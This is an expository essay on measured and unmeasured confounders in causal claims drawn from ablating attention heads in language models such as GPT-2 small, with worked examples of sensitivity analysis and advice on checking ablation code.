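# Measured and unmeasured confounders in causal claims about neural network components

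## What an ablation shows and where a confounder can enter

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by what its parts compute. In ablation, one of its standard experiments, a researcher replaces the output of a component, such as an attention head, a neuron or a layer, with uninformative values and measures how much the network's behaviour changes. If the network gets worse at some task, the researcher concludes that the component contributes to the task, and often names the component's function. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, compare the procedure with lesion studies in neuroscience, where researchers infer what a brain region does from the abilities lost after damage to it.

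The inference fails if something other than the loss of the named function made the network worse. The rival explanation that statisticians have studied most is the confounder, a common cause of the supposed cause and the outcome. A researcher who has measured a confounder can match on it, adjust for it or hold it fixed. These methods do not directly address unmeasured confounders, so epidemiologists use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong such a confounder would have to be to overturn the result. Applying either approach to neural networks takes some care, because an ablation is an experiment, and experiments are the usual remedy for confounding.

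Suppose a language model receives the text "river stone lamp coat. river stone lamp". The natural next word is "coat", and a researcher claims that a particular attention head supplies it by copying repeated words. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 heads, on 200 sequences of this form. Heads that copy repeated words in this way are called induction heads. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues defined them by their behaviour on random text, where they attend to earlier tokens whose preceding text matches the present text and raise the probability of those tokens.

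### One head in a transformer

GPT-2 is a transformer, as most current language models are. For every token of the text (a word or a piece of one) a transformer keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head adds its own vector:

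stream after attention = stream before + output of head 1 + … + output of head n

A head moves information from one token to another. It computes a value vector for each token up to the current one and takes an average of those vectors, weighted by the attention pattern. It then multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the product to the stream at the current token. In the example, when the model reaches the second "lamp", the copying head would put most of its weight on the first "coat", and its output would push the prediction towards "coat".

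Since the heads' outputs are summed, a researcher can remove one head by changing one term. *CRAFT* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical models that answer questions about images, bases its method on the fact that zeroing one head leaves the other heads in its layer unchanged. Later layers can still change, because they compute their outputs from the altered stream.

Normalisation complicates the sum further. Before a layer uses the stream, a normalisation step rescales the whole vector according to its spread. McCormick (2025) describes these steps as the exception to the additive picture because they produce a new vector by a non-linear operation. Elhage and colleagues left normalisation out of their analysis of small models because, up to a variable scaling, it folds into the neighbouring weights. That scaling matters for ablation because removing one head's term from the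 sum changes the rescaling of all the remaining terms.

### The intervention effect

Write A for the head's activation, Y for the outcome (here the log-probability of the right next word) and a for the replacement value. In zero ablation a is a vector of zeros. In mean ablation it is the average of A over a set of prompts, which may be a vector that no single prompt ever produces. In resample ablation it is the value that A took on some other prompt. Geiger and colleagues list these together with a variant that adds random noise to the activation. The intervention effect is then

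effect = E[Y] − E[Y | do(A := a)]

where E is the average over the tested prompts and, in resample ablation, over the draws of the replacement value too. The do-operator, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced, says that someone sets A to a. Without it, E[Y | A = a] would be the average over those runs in which A happened to equal a. Geiger and colleagues put the difference formally. In their causal models every variable has a mechanism, a function that gives its value from the values of the others, and a hard intervention replaces the mechanism of the chosen variable with a constant while leaving all the other mechanisms alone.

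Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) define the same difference for a single prompt in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*. They treat the component as a mediator, a variable on the path from input to output, and subtract the metric on the run with the replacement from the metric on the normal run. Averaging this difference over prompts gives the effect above.

Huang's experiment gives an estimate of this quantity. He split his 200 sequences in half, zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn, and picked the five with the largest effects on one half. On the other half, zeroing one of these five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which multiplies its probability by about 0.66. This figure is specific to zero ablation on four-word sequences in GPT-2 small. Using the mean as the replacement value, or using other prompts, would measure a different quantity, so it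 is unclear what was measured if a report omits the replacement value or the prompts.

### Why setting the activation removes common causes

Confounding needs a particular arrangement of causes. Let U be how common the words in the prompt are. Suppose that common words produce larger activations in the head and are also easier to predict, by routes that have nothing to do with the head:

```
        U  (how common the words are)
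       / \
      v   v
      A -?-> Y
```

Then A and Y rise and fall together even if the arrow marked with a question mark does not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the classic example of a barometer. Atmospheric pressure moves the needle and also brings storms, so the needle predicts storms without causing them. The correlation disappears if an experimenter sets the needle with a randomising device, but survives if the experimenter watches the pressure and sets the needle to match. Removing the correlation therefore depends more on the setting being independent of the common cause than on a person having made it.

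Zero ablation makes the head's output fully independent of U, because the researcher sets that output to zero whatever the prompt contains. This removes the arrow from U to A. Zhu and colleagues prove this for their own case and add that any fixed replacement value will work, because the proof relies only on the activation no longer varying with U. Their preferred replacement meets this condition less well than zeros do. They take the activation from a matched run with the same image and question but without the misleading sentence, so it still varies with the image, and they list the image's ambiguity among the common causes.

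Their comparison is still valid for another reason, which applies to ablations generally. The researcher runs the same prompt twice, and everything upstream of the head is identical in both runs, so any difference between the two outputs comes from the setting of the activation. A doctor cannot make this comparison, because the same patient cannot both receive a drug and go without it at the same moment. Geiger and colleagues stress that the variables inside a network, by contrast, can be measured and manipulated with perfect precision. The average may have sampling error, since a hundred prompts need not resemble the next hundred, but the intervention effect has no confounder in the strict sense of the word.

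Ranking heads by their natural activation is another matter. Zhu and colleagues write the observed association as a sum:

E[Y | A = a] = E[Y | do(A := a)] + confounding bias

Their U includes lexical overlap between texts and visual ambiguity, and they show that the bias term is generally nonzero when U affects the activation and the answer by separate routes. The equation does not fix the size of the bias, but an invented example shows how large it can get. Suppose half the prompts use common words and half use rare ones. The head is active on 80% of the common-word prompts and 20% of the rare-word prompts. The model finds the right word in 90% of the common-word prompts and 50% of the rare-word prompts, whatever the head does. When the head is active, 80% of the prompts use common words, so the model succeeds in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of them. When the head is inactive, it succeeds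 in 58%.

Suppose the model succeeds on 70% of prompts when the researcher forces the head to be active on all of them, and also on 70% when the researcher forces it to be inactive. The head then has no effect on the success rate, although the 24-point gap looks like strong evidence for a copying head. In the equation, 82% is a causal part of 70% plus a bias of 12 points. This is confounding in the strict sense, and ablation removes it. Confounding can still affect the further conclusions that researchers draw from the effect.

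### From an effect to a function

"Zeroing this head lowers the probability of the repeated word" is a statement about an intervention. "This head copies repeated words" is a functional claim: it says that the effect arises because the head performs a named function. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, sort such statements with Pearl's three levels of causal question. Their worked example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. Put in terms of the copying head, the levels come out like this:

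| Level | Question | What a positive answer supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does the head's activation go with correct copying? | The activation predicts copying | Whether the model uses the activation |
| Intervention | Does replacing the activation change copying? | This replacement changes copying on the tested prompts | Whether this head is the copying mechanism, and whether the result holds on other kinds of text |
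| Counterfactual | On this one prompt, would another activation have changed the answer? | It would have changed this answer | Whether the same holds for other prompts |

Evidence at one level does not support a claim at a higher one, and an ablation gives evidence at the level of intervention. According to Joshi and colleagues, researchers who ablate a circuit (a set of connected components) can conclude that this ablation changes behaviour on the evaluated prompts. They cannot conclude that the behaviour arises only in that circuit, because other pathways may be able to produce it. Joshi and colleagues also distinguish sufficiency from necessity. Showing that an intervention on some components is enough to shift the output does not establish that the output depends on those components in any given case.

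Joshi and colleagues coded 186 claims from 50 papers and found that roughly half can be read as stronger than their methods support. The coding assigned common verbs such as "encodes" or "mediates" to levels of strength, so it measures how many claims a reader could take too strongly, not how many findings are wrong. They attribute the pattern to unsettled terminology.

The intervention and counterfactual levels are arguably harder to distinguish in a network than in medicine, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the head set to zero and observe the result. Joshi and colleagues reply in effect that a counterfactual claim requires a model of what stays fixed, and they list as an open question when patching an activation amounts to a counterfactual. Resolving this dispute would settle little about the copying head, since even rerunning every prompt would show only the effects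 of removing it. Geiger and colleagues describe the same limit, writing that ablation studies test whether a model uses a concept but "do not characterize how that concept is used."

The rival explanations at this step have a simple form:

```
A set to a --> copying lost -----------> Y falls
          \--> something else lost ----> Y falls
```

Huang's five heads may be an example of this. He also measured how much removing them hurt the model on small addition problems. Removing one of these heads lowered the model's log-probability by 0.412 on copying, which was 0.139 more than on addition. The drop on addition was therefore about 0.27, two thirds as large, even though that task has no repeated words to copy. The difference of 0.139 was only weakly distinguishable from what five random heads give (p = 0.078), and it shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274) in a larger rerun with 500 sequences.

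The positions of the heads are also evidence against the functional claim. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers. An induction head needs the stream at the first "coat" to already contain the information that "lamp" came just before, and a head in an earlier layer must put it there. Three of Huang's five heads are in the first layer, so they cannot be induction heads, even though removing them has a large effect on copying. They may provide information that an induction head uses in a later layer, or they may do something that most text requires.

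Huang rightly declines to say that the heads "compute induction". He places his result on his own scale, which has five levels: correlation, decodability, intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role. For GPT-2 small, he claims only an intervention effect.

*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) goes further, with better evidence than a single drop in performance. Removing induction heads hurt the models more when the prompt contained worked examples (the few-shot setting) than when it contained none, and removing as few as 1% of them caused a substantial loss. When the researchers blocked only the induction pattern in some of the heads, performance fell to about the level that full removal produced. This last experiment is the strongest evidence because it disrupts the supposed function more narrowly than ablation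 does. The contrast between the two settings is weaker evidence because, if a model without examples starts closer to chance, it has less room to fall, and general damage would produce the same contrast. The paper's conclusion that induction heads are a fundamental mechanism of learning from examples needs more evidence than either result provides.

The "something else" in the diagram lies downstream of the activation's setting and is part of the effect of that setting. Interpretability papers may call it a confounder, but strictly it isn't one, because it doesn't cause the setting, which the researcher alone decides. The loose usage is harmless as long as nobody takes it to mean that the effect was mismeasured.

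### Labelled heads against other heads

Strict confounding returns when researchers compare heads with one another. For example, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) scored each head by how well a decoder could recover a sequence's hidden context from it, and labelled heads above 85% as context matching heads. Zeroing these lowered the models' accuracy much more than zeroing an equal number of randomly sampled heads. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, zeroing the random heads had almost no effect. The researchers drew the random heads only from those scoring 55% or lower, so heads between the two thresholds belonged to neither group.

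Every number in that comparison comes from an experiment. The comparison as a whole is observational, since nobody assigned the labels by lot. Training produced the heads and a score picked some of them out. The unit of analysis has changed from the prompt to the head, the supposed cause is now having the labelled function, and the outcome is the size of the ablation effect. A property of heads can be a common cause of both:

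```
        layer of the head
       /                 \
      v                   v
   label  ------?----->  size of the ablation effect
```

Suppose heads in early layers tend to score high for copying, and removing them also does more damage because everything after them depends on their output. Heads labelled as copying heads will then show larger effects than random ones, even if copying plays no part. The size of a head's output could distort the comparison in the same way. Layer and output size would then be confounders in the strict sense, and the statistical tools for confounding would apply. Matching the comparison heads on layer removes confounding by layer, but not by variables that nobody recorded.

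The researcher's "copying heads" and "other heads" may be two ranges of one continuous scale. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites a result by Bansal and colleagues, who pruned heads in ascending order of copying score. Total copying capacity fell almost linearly from the first heads removed, which suggests that nearly all heads copy to some degree. The paper therefore identifies induction heads by the prefix-matching score alone, because the copying score distinguishes them less clearly. Any property that changes along the copying scale will differ between the researcher's two groups, and the difference will be larger when the thresholds are further apart.

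### Interventions that reach past their target

An experiment can mislead even when the experimenter freely chooses the setting. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an experimenter gives patients a drug that has no effect on their illness, and they recover because they expect to. The experimenter freely chose who would get the drug, so no common cause lies behind the choice. The link between taking the drug and recovery is still misleading, because giving the drug affected recovery through the patients' expectations rather than through the drug itself. The philosopher James Woodward and others therefore require an intervention to be surgical, meaning that it may change the outcome only through the variable it targets.

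A badly placed line of code can violate this requirement. Huang audited an existing ablation program and found that it zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention layer's output after the output matrix had mixed the heads together, so it removed part of every head instead of one whole head. Across the 144 heads, its results were almost uncorrelated with those of the correct procedure (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. Huang calls this a projection-level confound, which is again the loose sense, because the researcher set a different variable from the one in the claim and nothing caused both the setting and the outcome.

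With the code corrected, whether an ablation meets Woodward's requirement depends on what counts as the target. Mechanistic Validity's *A04 — Woodward Interventionism*, a project page that applies his criteria to ablation methods, warns that a head at exactly zero is unnatural and may set off non-linear reactions in the later normalisation and softmax steps, which it describes as "a confounding path". This warning doesn't apply if the target is the head's activation. The reactions occur because the activation changed, so their route to the outcome passes through the target, and they belong in the effect of setting A to zero. The warning does apply if the target is the copying function, because rescaling the whole stream, or feeding later layers an input unlike any they met in training, can make the model worse at predicting "coat" for reasons unrelated to the loss of copying. These collateral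 effects are comparable to the patients' expectation of recovery.

Collateral effects can also become confounders in the strict sense if we redraw the graph with "copying removed" as the supposed cause. The ablation then removes copying and also lowers Y through other routes, so it is a common cause of both. This redrawing is legitimate, but it needs a variable for how much copying was removed, defined by more than the fact that the researcher zeroed the head. An ordinary ablation study records the activation it replaced and the output that followed, but has no such variable.

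## Why controlling known confounders and resisting unknown ones are different questions

The comparison between labelled heads and other heads raises two questions about confounding. The first is whether the researcher held the listed confounders fixed, which anyone with the recorded data can check by comparing the layers and output sizes of the labelled and control heads. The second is how much confounding by unlisted properties would overturn the conclusion. The answer is a threshold, such as "a hidden property would have to account for three quarters of the difference". The recorded data cannot show whether such a property exists, so the researcher has to use knowledge from outside the study to judge whether one that strong is plausible.

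Statisticians treat controlling for known confounders and testing whether a conclusion would survive unknown ones as separate tasks. Researchers who work with observational data often report balance tests, which compare the groups on recorded variables. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) point out in *Making sense of sensitivity* that good results on these tests can't rule out confounding by variables that nobody observed. In a sensitivity analysis, as they describe it, the researcher first describes the hidden confounders that would change the conclusion, then uses expert knowledge of how the data arose to judge whether such confounders are plausible. Few researchers do this even where the tools are decades old. Cinelli and Hazlett counted 64 papers in three leading political science journals in 2017 that clearly described a causal strategy other than a randomised experiment, and only four included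 a formal sensitivity analysis.

### Two worlds with the same records

A hypothetical example shows why the control check cannot replace the threshold. Suppose a researcher zeroes each of a model's heads in turn on the copying task and measures the drop in the log-probability of the correct word, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Zeroing a head labelled as a copying head causes an average drop of 0.55 nats, and zeroing any other head causes an average drop of 0.15, a difference of 0.40.

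The labelled heads also have larger outputs, with an average norm (the length of the output vector) of 4 units against 2 for the others. In both groups, each extra unit of norm goes with 0.05 nats of extra drop, so norm accounts for 2 × 0.05 = 0.10 nats of the difference, which leaves 0.30 nats.

In what we can call the copying world, the labelled function causes the remaining 0.30. In the confounded world it causes nothing. There the labelled heads exceed the rest by 1.5 units of a property that nobody recorded, perhaps how heavily later layers rely on a head for purposes other than copying, and each unit of this property adds 0.20 nats to the drop. The average drops then have these parts:

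| Part of the average drop (nats) | Copying world, other heads | Copying world, labelled heads | Confounded world, other heads | Confounded world, labelled heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all heads | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Output norm | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Labelled function | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrecorded property | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| **Recorded drop** | **0.15** | **0.55** | **0.15** | **0.55** |

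The researcher sees only the norms, the labels and the bottom row, which are identical in the two worlds. If the researcher pairs each labelled head with another head of the same norm, the pairs are perfectly balanced on norm and differ by 0.30 nats on average in both worlds. Any other calculation on these records also gives the same result in both worlds, so none can distinguish a true effect of 0.30 nats from a true effect of zero.

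The scatter among individual heads can't distinguish the confounded world from the copying world. In the confounded world, if the unrecorded property varies from one labelled head to the next, the drops will vary with it. But heads in the copying world can also differ for unrecorded reasons, and those differences can produce exactly the same pattern. To tell the worlds apart, the researcher needs to measure the property or change it while leaving copying alone.

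The same records are consistent with many other combinations of bias and true effect. If the labelled heads had 0.75 units more of the property than the other heads, half of the matched comparison's estimate of 0.30 would be bias and half would be a true effect. If they had 0.5 units less, the true effect would be 0.40 and the matched comparison would underestimate it.

### Strength times imbalance

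The arithmetic of the example follows from a short derivation. Write L for the label (1 for labelled heads, 0 for the others), N for the norm and U for the unrecorded property, and suppose that their contributions add up:

drop = c + τL + βN + γU + e

Here c is a constant, τ is the effect of the labelled function, β and γ are the nats that each unit of N and U adds, and e is everything else, whose average we assume to be the same in both groups. Now compare heads that all have the same norm n. Their average drops are

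labelled heads: c + τ + βn + γ × (average U of labelled heads with norm n) + average e

other heads: c + βn + γ × (average U of other heads with norm n) + average e

Subtracting one line from the other removes c, βn and the average of e:

difference at equal norm = τ + γδ

where δ is the gap in average U between labelled and other heads of the same norm. The bias is γδ, the strength of the hidden confounder times its imbalance. In the confounded world this is 0.20 × 1.5 = 0.30. Cinelli and Hazlett derive the same product for least-squares regression with any number of recorded variables and describe it as the confounder's "impact times its imbalance".

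The 0.10 nats that norm explained is also a strength times an imbalance, 0.05 × 2, so the same formula applies to measured and unmeasured confounders. The researcher could subtract the bias due to norm because both factors were available from the records, but neither is available for U.

A property of heads does no harm if it has no effect on the size of the drop. It also does no harm, however large its effect, if labelled and other heads have equal amounts of it. *The sensitivity of linear regression coefficients' confidence limits* (2009) warns that an analysis based only on the confounder's link to the treatment is likely to overstate how sensitive the result is.

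The signs of the factors also matter. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes a common informal practice in which researchers "sign the bias", arguing from the directions of the two associations whether the estimate is too high or too low. If later layers rely more on labelled heads, and reliance makes ablation more damaging, the estimate is too high. This reasoning cannot show whether the excess is 0.03 nats or the whole 0.30.

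The formula gives a firmer limit for a property that a head either has or lacks, because the imbalance is then a difference between two proportions and cannot exceed 1. In our example, such a property would need an effect of at least 0.30 nats to explain away the result. If 80% of labelled heads and 20% of the others had the property, it would need an effect of 0.50 nats. *Why Does Parental Divorce Lower Children's Educational Attainment?* uses this version of the formula for the same problem in families, and subtracts the product of the imbalance and the effect from both the estimate and its confidence interval.

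Other properties have no natural unit. Cinelli and Hazlett observe that doubling the scale of such a confounder halves its strength per unit and doubles its imbalance, so "1.5 units" means little unless the unit is specified. Measures such as the E-value and the robustness value avoid this problem because they give the threshold without units.

### Judging the threshold

To cancel the effect in our example, a hidden confounder needs γδ = 0.30. Many pairs of values give this product, such as 0.20 nats per unit with an imbalance of 1.5, 0.10 with an imbalance of 3, or 0.60 with an imbalance of 0.5. The data determine exactly which pairs would cancel the effect, but not which values a real confounder would have.

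Cinelli and Hazlett use a study of Darfur to show how outside knowledge helps in judging an unmeasured confounder. In the study, people physically harmed in attacks on their villages were more favourable towards peace, with an estimated effect of 0.097 on an index from 0 to 1. A critic might object that people in the centre of a village were both more likely to be hurt and different in their attitudes. Suppose the injured were 25 percentage points more likely to live in the centre. Living there would then have to raise the index by about 0.4 to account for the whole effect. One could reply that the villages were small and fairly homogeneous, so such a large difference between centre and edge is hard to believe. This reply relies on knowledge of Darfur rather than on the regression, and a critic who knows the villages better may reject it. Cinelli and Hazlett think this approach helps because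 the two sides now argue about how much confounding would be a problem, instead of one side defending the design as perfect while the other lists possible flaws.

There is a serious objection to relying on such judgements. In *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, a paper on monitoring vaccines, Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023) report that in their experience people severely underestimate the bias in observational studies, especially studies they designed themselves. They prefer to estimate the likely bias from cases where the true effect should be zero. Researchers who study attention heads probably have even less to go on than epidemiologists, who have a long record of which habits and illnesses go together. But they have access to the whole network, whereas an epidemiologist can rarely go back and measure what a patient ate twenty years ago.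 Once someone names a suspect property, such as how much later layers rely on a head, a researcher can often compute it for every head and treat it as a measured confounder.

*The sensitivity of linear regression coefficients' confidence limits* raises the question of why anyone should measure confounders if hidden bias always remains possible. The two-worlds example suggests that controlling for a known confounder can strengthen a claim even when it lowers the threshold for explaining the claim away. Before the researcher controlled for norm, confounders, including norm, had to account for 0.40 nats to explain the whole difference. Afterwards, the remaining confounders have to account for only 0.30 nats, but the claim is better supported because the researcher has removed one real source of bias and a critic must now find another. It is therefore a mistake to compare the thresholds of two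 studies without checking what each had already controlled for.

### Four combinations

A claim can pass or fail each check independently. To illustrate each combination, suppose people who know the model well agree that unrecorded properties could add at most 0.40 nats to the difference between labelled and other heads, and that the known confounders could add at most another 0.60 nats in a study that ignores them. The claim is only that the labelled function has some effect.

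| | Plausible hidden confounding could overturn the conclusion | Plausible hidden confounding is too weak to overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| **Known confounders controlled** | After matching on layer and norm, 0.30 nats remain. Hidden bias could reach 0.40, so the true effect may be zero. | After matching on layer and norm, 1.20 nats remain. At least 0.80 would survive the hidden bias. |
| **Known confounders not controlled** | The raw difference from randomly chosen heads is 0.40 nats. The known confounders alone could produce it. | The raw difference from randomly chosen heads is 2.50 nats. Known and hidden confounders together reach 1.00, so at least 1.50 would survive. |

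Readers are most likely to misjudge the well-controlled claim with 0.30 nats, because they can easily mistake a long list of matched variables for evidence that nothing else could explain the result. The list is a sign of careful work, but properties outside it could still explain the result, and matching the listed variables more closely would not help with that.

The uncontrolled difference of 2.50 nats has the opposite fault. It ignores two obvious confounders but still supports the conclusion that the labelled function does something. Up to 1.00 nat of the difference may be bias, so the true effect could be as small as 1.50 nats, and the same evidence would not support a claim that the effect exceeds 2 nats. The threshold for how much bias is tolerable therefore depends on the conclusion as well as the study. Matching is also easy for heads, so there is little excuse for leaving it out.

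The recorded data determine a claim's row in the table, but its column depends on the agreed limits. If a critic made a good case for hidden bias of 1.30 nats, the claim with 1.20 nats would move into the fragile column even though the data had not changed.

On some measures of sensitivity, a result can appear resistant to unknown confounders even if the study controlled for no known ones. Cinelli and Hazlett's robustness value is calculated from only a regression's t-value and its degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of observations minus the number of fitted coefficients), so a researcher can calculate one for a comparison that controlled for nothing. *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) includes a simulated study with a robustness value of 0.83, meaning that a hidden confounder would have to explain 83% of the remaining variation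 in both exposure and outcome to remove the effect. The one covariate in that regression added almost nothing to the prediction of the outcome once the exposure was known (p = 0.051). The robustness value was high because the exposure and outcome were strongly associated.

### Why more data leave the bias in place

An estimate from a finite sample has three parts:

estimate = true effect + confounding bias + sampling error

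Sampling error, which comes from the choice of prompts, shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a hundred times as many prompts make it ten times smaller. The bias γδ does not depend on the sample size. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* draws the same distinction, stating that systematic errors, including confounding, would be present even in an infinitely large study.

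More data can make a confounded estimate more misleading to a reader who relies on the confidence interval. In the confounded world, where the true effect is zero, if the choice of prompts is the only source of sampling error, 25 prompts might give an interval of 0.30 ± 0.40, which runs from −0.10 to 0.70 and includes the true effect. With 2,500 prompts the interval becomes 0.30 ± 0.04, so the estimate looks ten times as precise but the interval no longer includes the true effect.

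Schuemie and colleagues produced this effect in a simulation with no causal effect and one weak confounder, which follows a standard normal distribution. Each unit of the confounder raises the probability of exposure by 10 percentage points, from an average of 30%, and the probability of the outcome by 1 point, from an average of 3%. As the sample grew, the interval narrowed around a relative risk above 1. The confounder averages about 0.33 among the exposed and −0.14 among the unexposed, a difference of 0.48 units. The bias formula multiplies this difference by 1 point per unit, so the outcome is 0.48 points more common among the exposed (3.33% against 2.86%). This gives a relative risk of about 1.17, when the true value is 1.

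The same reasoning applies to significance tests. Cinelli and Hazlett describe robustness to confounding as "impervious to sample size considerations". In their regression framework, the t-value is the strength of the association between treatment and outcome multiplied by the square root of the degrees of freedom. If that strength is 0.3, then 100 degrees of freedom give a t-value of 3 and 10,000 give a t-value of 30. The second result is much more significant, but a confounder of the same strength would reduce either estimate to zero. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum's measure of design sensitivity reflects this point, since it is the amount of hidden bias that would make "no effect" plausible in a large sample.

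Researchers use random seeds both to select prompts and to start new training runs. Selecting another batch of prompts adds data of the same kind. A new training run produces a new model with new heads, which can help if the link between the label and the hidden property was an accident of one run. But if training tends to give copying heads more of the property, averaging over many runs still leaves the average bias.

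In *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure*, Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026) describe how results across seeds misled them. They studied whether a network trained only to predict the next step of several time series also learns which series influence which. They read the influences from the network's weights and compared them with the true ones. Early experiments suggested that adding data from interventions gave their method an advantage over Lasso, a standard form of regression. They ran the comparison with 5 seeds and then with 20, and in the larger run the advantage was significant at p < 10⁻⁵ in all 12 configurations.

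The dataset with interventions was also larger than the one without. When Lade and colleagues added a third dataset, which had no interventions but matched the size of the one that did, they attributed roughly 60% of the headline effect to sample size. The rest depended on an unusual kind of intervention that set a series to random values at every step. When they held the series constant instead, as zero ablation does with a head, only 3 of the 12 configurations gave significant results, and the average advantage was 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that adding seeds makes a noisy measurement more precise but "cannot diagnose a missing structural control."

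This experiment tested reading causal structure from weights, so it is evidence about seeds, not about any network component. It is also a milder case than the confounded world, because the dataset sizes were known from the start and a control check could expose the problem, as one eventually did. If the confounder had been a property nobody had recorded, running multiple seeds would have been just as useless, and nobody could have built a matched dataset to correct for it.

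### What stability and certified intervals measure

Interpretability researchers have begun to report uncertainty more carefully, and their methods address the sampling error in the equation above and some choices of method. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much a circuit changes when researchers repeat the discovery process. They drew 100 resampled sets of prompts for each of three tasks in three language models and compared the resulting circuits by their Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average index was 0.561. Paraphrasing the prompts gave more stable circuits, with an average of 0.799, while some changes of method gave circuits with almost no overlap. In one task, a circuit from one combination of settings had an index of only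 0.086 with the median circuit across the settings they tried.

These results weaken any claim about a component's function that rests on a single run. A head that drops out of the circuit when the prompts change slightly is a poor candidate for a functional claim, whatever the confounders. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 under resampling as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. Meeting that minimum would not distinguish the two worlds, because a hidden property that makes the labelled heads damaging to remove will do so on every resampled set of prompts, so the same heads would appear each time. Méloux and colleagues similarly separate instability, which they measured, from non-identifiability, in which the observed data cannot single out one circuit even with infinite samples. They write that instability is consistent with non-identifiability but does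 not prove it.

Researchers often watch results come in and stop when they look convincing, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too narrow. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses this subtler form of sampling error with confidence sequences, which remain valid however often the researcher checks the results. The researcher must first declare a score, a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions, and the guarantee covers only the average score under those choices.

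Asiaee tested circuits in GPT-2 small on a task in which the model works out which of two named people receives something. He ran the model on corrupted prompts, restored the circuit's activations from the clean prompts, and measured how much of the lost performance came back. He could certify an average recovery of at least 90% with 102 samples for a circuit of 13 heads and 110 samples for a circuit of only 3. Both certificates can be correct, so certifying high recovery doesn't establish which set of heads is the mechanism.

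The declared interventions can matter more than the width of the interval. Asiaee also compared a network that classifies handwritten digits with a compressed version of it, swapping internal values between inputs in both. The two agreed in 98.4% of trials when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in 55.9% when the chance was 50%. Asiaee states that the method addresses estimation and leaves open whether an explanation captures the causal structure of interest. A researcher in the confounded world, where the labelled function has no effect, could still certify the 0.30-nat difference to any precision, given a suitably bounded score and enough computing time.

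## How to control for the confounders that were measured

Controlling for the known rival explanations of an ablation result takes five steps. The researcher checks that the code ablates the intended component, chooses a metric that can detect damage, selects candidates on one set of prompts and tests them on another, compares them with similar components, and repeats the comparison with other replacement values. The order matters because a well-matched control doesn't help if the code ablated the wrong component. Only the comparison with similar components controls for confounders in the strict sense, but a claim can fail at any of the five steps. Huang's study of GPT-2 small follows the first four.

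### Checking what the code ablates

An attention layer in GPT-2 places the outputs of its 12 heads side by side in one long vector and multiplies that vector by the output matrix, which mixes them. The ablation has to happen before the mixing. Suppose a layer has two heads that output one number each, h1 and h2, and the output matrix turns them into two channels:

channel 1 = 2h1 + 3h2

channel 2 = h1 − h2

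To remove head 1, the code should set h1 to zero, which leaves 3h2 and −h2. The faulty program that Huang audited did the equivalent of setting channel 1 to zero. This also removes head 2's contribution to channel 1 and leaves head 1's contribution to channel 2 in place.

The mistake raises no error and produces believable numbers, because zeroing any part of the layer's output changes the predictions. In GPT-2 small, the faulty results differed from the correct ones by an average of 0.067 nats per head, more than twice the average effect of a head. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the faulty and correct results were also nearly uncorrelated (r = 0.001, compared with 0.057 in GPT-2 small), and the two lists of the five most important heads again did not overlap.

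Before each experiment, Huang's code tests that the hook (the piece of code that alters an activation during a run) zeroes only the requested head's numbers, and that removing the hook restores the original output exactly. It also tests that the faulty hook changes the predictions without changing the head's own numbers. Passing these tests rules out that the measured effect comes from some other mixture of heads. The tests take little compute and involve no statistical judgement, so there is little reason to skip them.

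### Choosing a metric with room to move

GPT-2 small gets 99.5% of the copying sequences right and none of the addition problems, so accuracy is a poor measure on both tasks. On copying, the average log-probability of the right word is −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.44. A loss of 0.412 nats lowers this by about a third, to 0.29, but a word with that probability can easily still be the model's top prediction, so accuracy might hardly change.

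The addition task is more misleading, because a floor can make a component look specific to one task when it isn't. The model's accuracy on addition is already 0%, so no ablation can lower it. A researcher who measured accuracy on both tasks and saw only copying get worse would conclude that the heads matter for copying and not for addition. But ablating the same heads lowers log-probability on addition by about 0.27 nats.

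The floor may also be chance accuracy. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablated circuits for six tasks in several small language models. Gemma 2 2B answered 51% of their true-or-false logic problems correctly before any ablation, and removing the circuit for that task barely lowered its accuracy. They treat this as expected for a model near chance, so it is not evidence that the circuit is unimportant.

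Log-probability avoids the floor and the ceiling, but comparisons between tasks then depend on the scale. The average log-probability on addition is −7.44, a probability of about 0.0006. The five heads' effect on addition is two thirds of their effect on copying when measured on the log scale. On the probability scale, the heads look almost perfectly specific to copying, because the probability falls by about 15 percentage points on copying and about 0.01 on addition. The log scale is fairer here, because the probability on a task the model cannot do has almost no room to fall.

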